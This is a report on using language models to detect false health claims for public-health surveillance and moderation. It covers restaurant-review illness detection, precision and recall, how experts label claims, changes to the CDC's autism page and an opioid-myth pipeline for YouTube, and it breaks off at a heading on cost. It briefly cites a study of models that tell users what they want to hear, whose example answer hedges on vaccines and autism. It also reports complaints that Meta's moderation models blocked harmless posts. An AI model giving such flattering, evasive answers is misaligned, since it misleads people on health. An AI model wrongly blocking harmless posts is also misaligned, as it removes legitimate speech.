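# Using large language models for public-health surveillance with expert oversight

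## How health agencies and platforms use language models to read text

The CDC, the national public-health agency of the United States, defines public-health surveillance as the "systematic, ongoing collection, management, analysis, and interpretation of data", followed by dissemination. Agencies use the results to decide on action. For influenza, clinics report how many patients arrive with flu-like symptoms, and an agency uses those counts to work out the timing, location and size of an outbreak. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes this goal.

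Counts based on medical visits miss people who don't seek care. The UK has an estimated 2.4 million cases of foodborne illness a year, but only about one in ten people with a stomach illness seek medical attention, according to *Review GIDE* (Laurence, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Some of the others complain online, so health agencies have become interested in restaurant reviews and social-media posts. Companies that run online platforms need to sort the same kind of text to decide which posts may stay up. Neither the agencies nor the companies have enough staff to read it all. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can then follow written instructions, offer a way to sort it.

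### Watching online text, and policing it

Infoveillance is surveillance that uses information from the internet. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) divided it into the study of what people search for and the study of what they publish. Vaccination was a leading example, because health officials want to know when false claims about vaccines surge so that they can answer them. Keywords were already easy to count in 2009, but ideas were harder because people can express the same idea in many ways. Eysenbach wrote that no sound method existed for automatically tracking how common vaccine-discouraging information was.

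New York City's health department searched restaurant reviews for unreported food poisoning before large language models existed. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes a nine-month pilot with the review site Yelp and Columbia University. Software scored about 294,000 reviews on three criteria: words such as "vomit" in a context that suggested food poisoning, two or more people ill, and a delay of at least ten hours between meal and symptoms. An epidemiologist then read the 893 reviews whose average score reached 0.5. Of these, 499 (56%) described something consistent with foodborne illness. The other 394 contained relevant words but did not report such an illness, as in "I didn't get sick at all after my meal".

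The department picked out 129 reviews for investigation and interviewed 27 of the reviewers. The interviews uncovered three outbreaks that nobody had reported, in which 16 people fell ill. Inspectors found several food-handling violations at each of the three restaurants. Only 3% of the recent illnesses described in the reviews had also been reported to the city's complaint line. Staff spent a good deal of time reading reviews, messaging and interviewing reviewers, and inspecting restaurants.

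Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to use searches, went less well. Google's engineers began work in 2008 on a system that estimated flu activity from the volume of certain search queries. They chose the queries by comparing some 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from official flu reports, which was almost certain to pick up terms that merely rise and fall with the winter. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. After a revision, its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the 2012–2013 season they were more than double the official figure. Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting further searches to users, probably altered the behaviour the system relied on. Official figures three weeks old estimated current flu better than Flu Trends did, although combining the two beat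 either alone. Google stopped running the public site in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would instead supply data to institutions specialising in infectious disease.

In moderation, a platform decides whether to remove, demote, label or annotate what users post. A detector's output can change what happens to one person's post, whereas in surveillance it is usually added to a count or passed to an investigator. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest example of the move to language models. For years it used older automated tools alongside human moderators hired through contractors. By March 2026 it had started testing tools that run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With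 AI* (2026), gave scams and illegal content as the targets and did not mention health claims. In a statement quoted by RTÉ, Meta said it would "still have people who review content".

By mid-2026, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company was aiming for 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. These figures are relative and mean little without the reviewers' error rate. Some employees complained that the models were hiding or blocking harmless posts and that the company didn't measure performance adequately, which Meta disputes.

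### Turning a model into a detector

People turn a language model into a detector by choosing the categories, writing the instructions and, if the output is a score, setting the threshold above which a text is flagged. The categories might be "reports a stomach illness" and "does not report a stomach illness". The study of opioid myths discussed later classified texts by whether they supported a particular myth.

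The quickest way to classify text with a language model is to rely on written instructions alone. The user describes the categories, pastes in a post and asks for an answer, which a short program converts into true or false. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the instructions contain no worked examples. In few-shot classification, the instructions also include a handful of texts labelled with the correct category. Neither method changes the model itself, so a health agency can revise its definition of a case and run the new version the same day.

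In fine-tuning, engineers take an existing model, often a small one, and continue training it on hundreds or thousands of labelled texts, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers match the labels. The resulting model does one job, is cheap to run and gives predictable output, but adding a category requires new labels and more training.

The first two routes still need expert labels, the categories that qualified people assign to texts, to check whether the instructions work and to choose between rival wordings. Laurence and colleagues had about 3,000 restaurant reviews labelled under a protocol that UKHSA epidemiologists designed. They used a fifth of the reviews to select the best instructions and kept the rest for the final test, because a score on the texts used for selection would overstate how well the chosen instructions work.

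### Measuring the errors

In a hypothetical example, experts read 1,000 posts that mention a treatment and find 50 that support a myth about it. A detector then scans the same posts.

| | Supports the myth | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the post | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Detector leaves it alone | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 posts in the top row that do not support the myth are false positives, because the detector flagged them wrongly. The 10 myth-supporting posts that it did not flag are false negatives. Four measures can be calculated from the table.

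- Precision is the share of flagged posts that the detector flagged correctly: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the posts sought that it found: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of the posts not sought that it rightly left alone: 890 of 950, or about 94%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.80), which comes to 0.53.

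The F1 score uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flagged every post might have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.53, while the F1 score would be below 0.10.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the detector put in the right category, is misleading here, although it is the measure most people would choose. The detector got 40 + 890 of the 1,000 posts right, an accuracy of 93%. A detector that never flagged anything would miss all 50 posts that support the myth, but its accuracy would be higher, at 95%, because it would be right about the other 950. When one category is much more common than the other, as is usually the case when the thing sought is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how well a detector handles the common category.

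Published scores can have the same problem. Many studies report micro F1, which is calculated from the pooled counts of all categories. When every text gets exactly one category, micro F1 equals accuracy, which is 0.93 in the table. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores. These are 0.96 for the "does not support" category and 0.53 for the myth category, so macro F1 is 0.75. For a rare health claim, the relevant score is the F1 for that category alone.

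Recall is the hardest of these measures to estimate, because someone has to read posts that the detector did not flag. In the New York pilot, the epidemiologist read only the 893 reviews above the threshold. The results therefore give a precision of 56% but no estimate of recall, and the department could say only that it might have missed some illnesses. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them but also sent the epidemiologist more irrelevant reviews.

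### How well the three routes work

The UKHSA study made a fairly direct comparison of models on a surveillance task, deciding whether a review reported a stomach illness. Laurence and colleagues tested seven openly downloadable language models, given no examples, one or five, against RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned. The best was Mistral-Large, a 2024 model, when given instructions and five examples. It had a precision of 0.885 and a recall of 0.949 for the illness category, finding about 878 of 925 reports of illness and wrongly flagging about 113 of the 1,531 other reviews. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 0.878 on a smaller test set.

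These scores come from an unusual sample. The team first kept only reviews that contained a relevant keyword, under 1% of the total, and 37% of the reviews they then labelled reported illness. The test was demanding because reviews that mention sickness without reporting it are harder to classify than ordinary praise for the food. But a detector would have lower precision on a stream where genuine reports are much rarer, if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

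Models working from instructions had a larger advantage over the fine-tuned model where labels were scarce. The team had only 500 labelled reviews for identifying symptoms, and the fine-tuned model's micro F1 fell to 0.80, against 0.92 for the best model working from instructions. In *Natural Language Processing for Digital Health*, Sarker, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reviewed work on an earlier generation of models and concluded that smaller fine-tuned models still performed better when labelled data were plentiful. The two findings are reasonably consistent. Models have improved a great deal since both, and fine-tuning probably now needs more labels to outperform instructions.

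In the same UKHSA study, adding examples to the prompt improved the best model's detection of illness from 0.90 to 0.92 on the texts used for selection, but made every model worse at listing the foods that a review mentioned. Wording mattered more, as two similar-looking sets of instructions could produce results ten percentage points apart on the same task, even with the model that was steadiest overall. The models of late 2026 would need testing to see if this still holds, but it is a good reason to report the exact instructions along with the model's name.

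### How much is in routine use

Health agencies have tested far more uses of language models for reading text than they have adopted. UKHSA's *How we are pioneering artificial intelligence applications in public health* (March 2025) described the restaurant-review project as still research, with unsolved problems with data access and quality. The agency still had people checking a second project, on survey answers from people living with HIV, and its own staff were trying out a third, which looks for contradictions between guidance documents.

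*The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, Tatton and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest search for AI in actual public-health practice. It is a scoping review, a survey of what evidence exists on a subject. The team screened 5,400 records published between January 2020 and July 2025, read 155 in full and kept 8 reports. To be included, a report had to describe a tool that public-health professionals had used in work that could have affected the public, which ruled out trials of promising systems. Three of the eight were about chatbots, two about symptom checkers, two about software for sifting research papers and one about forecasting demand for health services. None was about a system for finding health claims online.

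Eight is a surprisingly low number, though it somewhat undercounts uses in surveillance. The review covered only high-income countries and excluded outbreaks because others had already researched AI there extensively. Systems that read reports of illness would be expected mainly in outbreak detection. Small local teams may also use AI without writing about it in a journal. Still, the same researchers found 44 potential uses of AI in public health in a companion review, so far more uses have been proposed than documented in practice.

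About 5% of US local health departments were using AI in 2024, according to a survey released through PR Newswire. State and territorial agencies use it more, but mostly for office work. In *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), a survey by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), 30% of agencies used AI for administration, 14% (six agencies) used it for disease surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling, and about a third didn't use it at all. As barriers, 64% cited the lack of established guidance on using AI in public health, and 45% cited doubts about the accuracy of the data it produces.

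## What counts as a false health claim and who decides

Researchers calculate a detector's precision and recall from expert labels, so somebody first has to define the category being labeled. Many studies use "health misinformation", which is a poor choice because it combines claims that are false, misleading, unsupported by evidence or disputed by experts. The term also tends to imply that a claim does harm, which is a separate matter.

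### False, misleading, unsupported, contested

A health claim is false if good evidence contradicts it. The best-known example is "the MMR vaccine causes autism". Researchers have done large studies of this vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, and found no link to autism. "This tea prevents migraines" is unsupported if nobody has tested the tea, and it could turn out to be true. Treating it as false may be reasonable when someone is selling the tea, but a detector that treated all unsupported claims as false would flag every untested home remedy. A claim is contested if qualified people who know the evidence still disagree. "Every man of 60 should have a blood test for prostate cancer" is contested because screening finds some dangerous cancers early but also leads to treatment that some men didn't need.

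Claims that mislead by omission are harder to label because everything they state may be true. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 900 of them vaccinated, and a virus puts 1% of vaccinated people and 5% of unvaccinated people in hospital. Nine vaccinated and five unvaccinated residents are hospitalized, so "Most of the patients in our hospital are vaccinated" is true, but it leaves out that the vaccine cut the risk of hospitalization by 80%.

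Vagueness can have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a paper on models that tell users what they want to hear, includes an example in which a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad answer mentions "various theories" and calls the science "complex and still debated". It doesn't affirm the link, but it leaves out that scientists overwhelmingly reject it.

Advice can also be right for most people and wrong for some. "Drink plenty of water" is bad advice for a dialysis patient whose doctors have limited their fluids. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites health professionals who make online content and who think such overgeneralised messages can do as much damage as outright misinformation. The paper proposes judging Bangla posts on cultural sensitivity, potential for harm and quality of communication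 as well as accuracy.

Harm needs a separate label from accuracy because it depends on what people do with a claim. "Eating carrots lets you see in the dark" is false but does almost no damage. "Statins can cause muscle pain" is true, but a patient who reads it and stops taking the drug may have a heart attack.

### Repeating a claim without making it

A text can contain a false claim that its writer does not believe. The invented posts below all connect the MMR vaccine with autism, and a keyword search would find most of them.

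| Post | What the writer does |
|---|---|
| "The MMR jab causes autism." | Asserts the claim |
| "My aunt says the MMR jab causes autism." | Reports it |
| "Sure, and the MMR jab made my dog autistic too." | Mocks it |
| "The MMR jab doesn't cause autism." | Rebuts it |
| "My autistic son had his MMR jab in May and stopped talking in June." | Describes an experience |

Only the first writer clearly asserts the claim. The post about the aunt could be a warning or a complaint about her, and a labeller might need the rest of the conversation to tell. Real rebuttals can also be imprecise. One post in *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse* (2025), a study of ten years of posts about vaccines, mentions autism only to object that it is genetic. The researchers rightly labelled the post pro-vaccine, although "genetic" is a simplification.

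The parent's post is the hardest to classify. Both dates may be correct, and the parent never says the vaccine was the cause, though most readers will take it that way. A platform that labelled the post misinformation would in effect be calling an honest parent a liar. An agency monitoring vaccine side effects wants reports like this one, even though a single report can't establish a cause. Posts about personal experience therefore need their own category.

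Longer texts do several of these things at once. Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives*, divided 60 YouTube videos into 1,191 claims, about 13 per minute. In their example, a speaker discussing testosterone therapy says that Joe has been on it since his 40s and finds it helps him stay strong. The team records a fact about Joe's history and, separately, a claim about the therapy's benefit that rests on Joe's word. They label each claim with a topic, a stance and six other attributes, such as the kind of evidence behind it and how certain the speaker sounds.

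The extra attributes matter because two claims can share a topic and a stance and still differ greatly. In one pair, a speaker first gives a figure for how far testicular function falls during the therapy, then only calls the fall dramatic. A detector that recorded only topic and stance would treat these as the same claim. But the labelling is laborious, and the two people who did it were specialists in language processing. They could describe how a speaker supports a claim, but judging whether the claim is true takes a different skill.

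### How clinicians labelled pregnancy videos

*RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to judge the accuracy and harm of medical statements separately. The team searched TikTok for 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth, and took the top six videos for each. Three clinicians, drawn from obstetrics, gynaecology and internal medicine, reviewed each video and marked medical statements in its transcript. The dataset has 409 labelled sentences or paragraphs.

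The team defined inaccurate information as anything "not supported by scientific evidence or not part of standard clinical practice", and harmful information as "medically dangerous health information that causes adverse consequences". Their example of an inaccurate but harmless claim is "You should eat vegetables to make your baby smarter". The claim that "our fertility cocktail will improve your fertility" is both inaccurate and harmful, presumably because a buyer might take something unsafe or put off seeing a doctor.

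This definition of inaccuracy covers unsupported claims as well as false ones. Its reference to "standard clinical practice" also brings in some contested claims, because practice differs between hospitals and countries. The definition of harm refers to actual consequences, but the clinicians had only the videos' content as evidence, so they must have been judging what could happen to someone who followed the advice.

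About 30% of the statements were inaccurate and 16% were harmful. Labeling inaccuracy and harm separately also produced different rankings of the 56 questions. When the team ranked them by how much inaccurate information they drew, and again by how much harmful information, only four questions appeared in the top ten of both lists.

The clinicians agreed on the accuracy of individual statements 83% of the time and on harm 87% of the time. Randolph's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.81 for harm. For whole videos, agreement fell to 68% on accuracy and 76% on harm. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would agree half the time, so 68% is fairly low. The figures for statements may also overstate agreement, since the team kept only statements that at least two clinicians had labeled the same way.

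Balloli and colleagues looked at 30 of the disagreements and found that most were about interpretation or best practice. One clinician thought hot baths raised the risk of miscarriage, and another thought they were fine. Two others disagreed over a video that defined too little amniotic fluid as a measurement below 5 cm. One accepted this, while the other wanted the test to use a 2 cm by 2 cm pocket of fluid. Doctors use both methods, so settling the matter would have taken a rule about which guideline to follow rather than more medical knowledge. The instructions only asked the clinicians to "use your medical judgment".

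### From expert agreement to a true label

Researchers who test a detector against expert labels usually rely on an argument that they don't spell out:

1. Qualified experts agree on the labels.
2. If qualified experts agree on a label, it is true.
3. A detector that matches true labels is good at finding false claims.
4. Therefore, researchers can judge a detector by how often it matches the experts.

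How often experts agree depends partly on what researchers count. The same clinicians, reviewing the same videos, agreed 83% of the time on individual statements and 68% of the time on whole videos. Researchers can also raise agreement by dropping disputed items, but this makes the test easier. A defender of the argument could reply that no field has perfect agreement and that a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. If three experts each label 90% of texts correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972).

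However, experts' mistakes are often not independent, which is the main problem with inferring truth from agreement. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guideline tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct those. If the guideline is outdated, three experts who rely on it could agree completely and all be wrong. Experts usually agree for a reason that other people can check, but then the evidence justifies the label, not the vote. For example, doctors' agreement that vaccines don't cause autism is convincing because of the studies behind it. Labels should therefore come with the evidence that the experts relied on.

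Labels should fit the detector's purpose, because even correct labels may mark the wrong property. A detector could match the "inaccurate" labels perfectly and still be of little use to a platform that wants to remove only dangerous claims.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will score 90%, while one that copies the experts' mistakes will score 100%. RELIANCE's video labels show how soon this becomes a problem. If the 68% agreement is an average over pairs of clinicians, all three agreed on about half of the videos, and a typical clinician matched the majority on about 84%. The best model also matched the majority on 84%. A model that scored higher would be better at predicting these clinicians' majority view, but it might not be more accurate.

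Imperfect labels can still show which of two detectors is better, as long as the mistakes don't favour one of them. They can also show whether a detector applies the experts' rule roughly as the experts would. These conclusions are more modest than the one in the argument, and agreement with the experts' labels is enough to support them. Surveillance often needs nothing more, since an agency can count posts claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism without using its detector to determine whether the claim is true. A platform that marks a post as false, however, needs that label to be correct.

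### When the official reference changes

Official positions change, sometimes for good reason, which is a problem for the many labellers who would avoid these difficulties by checking claims against an official source. In May 2021 the CDC told fully vaccinated Americans they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places, because the evidence suggested they rarely caught or passed on COVID-19. The more contagious Delta variant then spread, and in July investigators examined an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. About three-quarters of the 469 cases they identified were in fully vaccinated people, whose test results suggested they carried about as much virus as unvaccinated people did. The CDC went back to recommending indoor masks for vaccinated people in areas with high transmission.

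Health officials would have supported an expert who labelled "vaccinated people can easily spread COVID" as false in May, but not by August. Both the virus and the evidence had changed in between, so the expert was not necessarily careless. But anyone who used the May labels to test a detector in August would have scored a correct answer as an error.

The CDC's page on vaccines and autism changed without any comparable change in the evidence. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) stated that researchers had found no links between any vaccine ingredients and autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency replaced this text. The new version states that there is no evidence basis for saying vaccines don't cause autism, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link with the vaccines given to infants (Goodman, 2025, *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines*,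 CNN).

Defending the edit, a spokesman for the US health department told CBS News that studies had not "definitively ruled out potential associations" and that health agencies had ignored some research on possible biological mechanisms. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, objected that the department was asking scientists to prove a negative. She is right, because a study can only show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size. Larger studies can lower that limit, but never to zero. By the new standard, a statement that one thing does not cause another could never count as evidence-based.

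Medical societies rejected the change. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, called the absence of a link between vaccines and autism "clear and unambiguous". The evidence comes from 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering 5.6 million people, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A week after the edit, a group of organisations led by the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases wrote to the Senate health committee that the new federal messages conflicted with the scientific consensus (NFID, 2025).

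For a time, official sources contradicted one another, so a labeller told to follow the CDC could have defended either answer on whether the claim that vaccines cause autism was false. The CDC kept the heading "vaccines do not cause autism" on its revised page, with a note that it remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee. According to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025), other pages on the CDC and Food and Drug Administration websites still carried the statement that studies showed no link.

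The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support the president's nominee to run the agency. It added that scientists had not identified the root causes of autism but kept the sentence about what studies had not ruled out, according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. The agency also removed the reference to Cassidy, according to NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump’s CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents*. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that, by August, the health secretary's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

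The edits also make claims about what the CDC has said harder to judge. "The CDC no longer says that vaccines don't cause autism" is a reasonable description of the new text, but it may lead a reader to believe something false. Fact-checking systems can easily miss this. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes AI agents that check health posts. One post credited the CDC with revealing a 143,233% surge in cancers among vaccinated people. The agents searched for the CDC data and found a fact-check that traced the number to flawed calculations. Looking for the source works well when a post invents or distorts it, but a post that quotes the CDC's autism page correctly will pass that check, so the system also has to examine the studies.

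Published examples give only hints of how models handle the conflict. The November 2026 paper on models that tell users what they want to hear includes a good answer about autism that still begins with the scientific consensus against a link, so the researchers evidently didn't take the CDC's page as their standard. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations with Grok, the chatbot on X, includes a conversation in which Grok described the side effects of a vaccine preservative as usually mild "per CDC data". When the user asked whether the CDC was reliable, Grok replied that it had a strong track record but was "not flawless". The undated conversation may have taken place before the edit. A proper test would put the same questions to a model with and without web search and record which pages it relied on.

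People can also use changes of official position to support false claims. *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, describes how people online present new official guidance as proof that earlier statements were "lies". In KFF's April 2025 poll, 63% of American adults had come across the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, but under 5% considered it definitely true. Most were unsure, so many posts on the subject probably come from people with questions rather than committed believers.

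### Ways to fix a standard

A health agency's guidance is the obvious standard because it is public, covers most subjects and can change quickly in an emergency. A health department also needs its surveillance to connect with the advice it gives. But agencies answer to governments, and courts can intervene. KFF reported that a federal judge had put recent changes to the US childhood vaccine schedule on hold, so the official answer to even a simple question, such as whether a vaccine is on the schedule, may change from one month to the next.

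Professional societies are more independent of the government of the day. In the pregnancy study, recommendations from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists were among the reasons clinicians gave most often for their labels. Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many American paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and that some now write their own. But a society covers only its own specialty and looks after its members' interests, and parts of its guidance may rest on opinion where studies are lacking.

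Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question by a published method, come closest to the evidence. They are slow, answer narrow questions and go out of date. In July 2026 the CDC's page still cited a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys, because a 2014 government review had found it reliable. The study's publisher had retracted it in May because of "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. Anyone who uses a review as a standard has to keep checking whether the studies in it are still valid.

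A dated list of specific claims is the most practical standard for a detector, because experts can apply a specific claim more consistently than a general idea of misinformation, and outsiders can see which judgement they disagree with. The study of opioid myths in the next section used a list of eight. An entry might read "the MMR vaccine causes autism", followed by its status (false, unsupported or contested), the evidence, the date of the last check and any likely harm. Systematic reviews are usually the best place to start when deciding a claim's status, and medical societies and agencies can fill the gaps.

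The list also keeps counts comparable over time. If a detector instead flagged whatever contradicts the CDC, its count of posts repeating the autism claim could have dropped sharply after November 2025, even if people were posting exactly as before. With a list, the agency keeps counting the same claim and changes only its status, if the evidence calls for that. But a detector working from a list can't find a myth that nobody has added yet, so someone still has to read a sample of the posts that match nothing on the list.

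## How a detector of opioid myths was built and tested against experts

*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks YouTube videos for a fixed list of eight myths about opioid addiction. The team published enough detail to follow each step, from the choice of search terms to the final cost.

Opioid use disorder is the clinical name for addiction to opioids such as heroin, fentanyl and oxycodone. The United States had about 108,000 drug overdose deaths in 2022. The main treatments are methadone and buprenorphine (often sold as Suboxone), which are opioids themselves. A steady dose prevents withdrawal and reduces craving, so patients can live fairly normally and are less likely to die of an overdose. Someone who hears that these medicines just swap one addiction for another may refuse them or stop taking them too early.

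### The eight myths and the videos

The detector looks for these claims, slightly shortened here:

1. Medication for opioid addiction merely replaces one drug with another.
2. Opioid addiction is a self-imposed condition, not a treatable disease.
3. The ultimate goal of treatment is abstinence from all opioids.
4. Only people with certain characteristics are vulnerable to addiction.
5. Physical dependence or tolerance is the same as addiction.
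6. Detoxification is an effective treatment.
7. People should take medication only for a short time.
8. Kratom, a plant-based drug, is a safe and non-addictive alternative to opioids.

Five of the eight myths come from ElSherief and colleagues' 2024 study of posts on four online platforms, and the other three come from clinical sources. Clinical researchers checked the list. Most of the claims conflict with evidence, but the third is partly about values. Evidence that people who stop their medication relapse more often can't settle what a patient should aim for.

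The team wanted videos that people were likely to see, so they chose eight topics, including fentanyl, methadone and kratom, using Google Trends, which shows how popular search terms are. They collected 225 popular searches on these topics and narrowed them to 73. For each search, they took YouTube's top ten results under each of four sorting options: relevance, upload date, view count and rating. This produced 2,893 results, which came to 1,776 videos once repeats were removed.

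In December 2024 they also collected YouTube's recommendations. Starting from the search videos, they took the top four videos recommended alongside each one, then the top four alongside each of those, and so on for five rounds. This produced 342,707 recommendations of 164,085 different videos.

### What the experts did

Six clinical researchers who study substance use at a US medical school labelled 310 of the search videos. One had a PhD, four had master's degrees and one was an undergraduate assistant. They recorded whether each video supported, opposed or did neither for each of eight myths, which produced 2,480 expert labels.

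All six labelled the first 20 videos, groups of three labelled the next 80, and pairs labelled the remaining 210. At about three minutes a video, this was roughly 39 hours of work in total, which the researchers fitted around their own jobs over nearly three months.

The six experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Agreement was highest on kratom (0.81) and lowest on detoxification (0.67). When the experts disagreed, Jung, who was not one of the six, watched the video and chose the label. The hardest test labels therefore depend most on a single person without the experts' training.

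The three categories also don't include a separate one for personal experience. One published example of support for the third myth is "I don't want to be stuck on [methadone] forever", which could be a general claim about treatment or just what one patient wants. A published example for the fourth myth is the question "Why are Autistic people more prone to addiction?" But a group can be at higher risk without being the only one at risk, so the question doesn't really support the myth. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, picked out these excerpts after being instructed to count "subtle undertones and implications" as support.

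### A large model, and a small one trained on its labels

The team first tested ten language models from 2024 on the experts' videos. Each model checked a video for the eight myths one at a time. For each myth, it received the myth's definition and the video's title, description, transcript and tags, and had to choose a category, quote a short excerpt and justify its choice.

GPT-4o did best when its instructions included five labelled examples per myth. With these examples, its macro F1, averaged over "supports", "opposes" and "neither", ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 across the myths. On the myth that dependence is the same as addiction, the examples raised the score from 0.57 to 0.82. The examples came from the 310 expert-labelled videos, so the team scored each myth on the other 305.

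Running GPT-4o on all the recommended videos would have cost too much, so the team used it to train a cheaper model, a technique called distillation. GPT-4o labelled the 1,466 search videos that the experts had not seen. For each myth, the team then fine-tuned a separate copy of DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 186 million parameters that can run on a single graphics processor, to reproduce those labels. They trained on four-fifths of the videos and used the other fifth, the validation set, to adjust the settings. The small models' macro F1 against the experts' labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.78.

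A small model splits a video's text into pieces called tokens and reads only the first 1,024, or about 750 English words. The title and description come first, so a long description leaves less room for the transcript. Even with no description, the limit would cut off most speakers after about five minutes, and the search videos averaged just over seven minutes.

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, show that shortening transcripts can make a language model miss many more misleading videos. They tested a model on 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of them false or misleading. With full transcripts, it missed one of the 64. When they shortened the transcripts by summarising them, retrieving relevant passages or extracting medical sentences, it missed between 9 and 32. Part of the change was that the model flagged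 fewer videos of any kind. It wrongly flagged six of the ten sound videos with full transcripts, and two to four with shortened ones. Wake and colleagues did not test cutting a transcript off at a fixed length, so their result is only indirect evidence about the opioid detector.

### Which videos go to the larger model

The full pipeline uses the small model for most videos. It applies two rules to identify the ones the small model is likely to get wrong and sends those to GPT-4o.

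The first rule is based on the small model's confidence. For each video, the model produces three probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.55 for "supports", 0.40 for "neither" and 0.05 for "opposes". If the highest is below a threshold, the video goes to GPT-4o. The team tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on the validation set and chose the one that gave the best macro F1 on the videos not sent to GPT-4o.

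Under the second rule, if the small model's F1 score for a category was below 0.8 on the validation set, every video it puts in that category goes to GPT-4o, regardless of the model's confidence. The final pipeline sends a video to GPT-4o if either rule applies.

| Myth | Videos experts labelled as supporting it | GPT-4o alone | Small model alone | Full pipeline | Share sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
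| 1. Replaces one drug with another | 70 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 60% |
| 2. Self-imposed, not a disease | 61 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 3. Abstinence is the goal | 79 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 67% |
| 4. Only certain people are vulnerable | 16 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 31% |
| 5. Dependence is addiction | 42 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 28% |
| 6. Detoxification works | 69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 52% |
| 7. Medication only briefly | 66 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 44% |
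| 8. Kratom is safe | 19 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 5% |

The scores in the table are macro F1. For the first myth, the small model alone scored 0.77. The confidence rule sent 31% of the test videos to GPT-4o and raised the score to 0.81, while the second rule sent 53% and raised it to 0.84. Using both rules together sent 60% of the videos to GPT-4o and raised the score to 0.86, almost the same as using GPT-4o for every video.

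The rules fail on the fifth myth. GPT-4o could score 0.82 on it, but the pipeline reached only 0.68 because it left 72% of the videos to the small model, which got many of them wrong.

The likely reason is that the second rule never applied to the "neither" category. On the recommended videos, the pipeline sent only 5.4% of all labels to GPT-4o. Nearly all of those videos had nothing to do with opioid myths, so if the rule had covered "neither" for even one of the eight myths, the figure would have exceeded 10%. GPT-4o therefore often rechecks a video that the small model labels "supports" or "opposes", but not a myth-supporting video that the small model confidently labels "neither". This should improve precision more than recall. For the fifth myth, the second rule sent on 23% of the test videos, although the experts had put 33% in the supporting or opposing categories, so the small model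 had probably labelled many of those "neither".

The team tried two other measures of uncertainty on the first myth. Both reached 0.87, but they sent 90% of the videos to GPT-4o, which would have defeated the purpose.

### Time and cost

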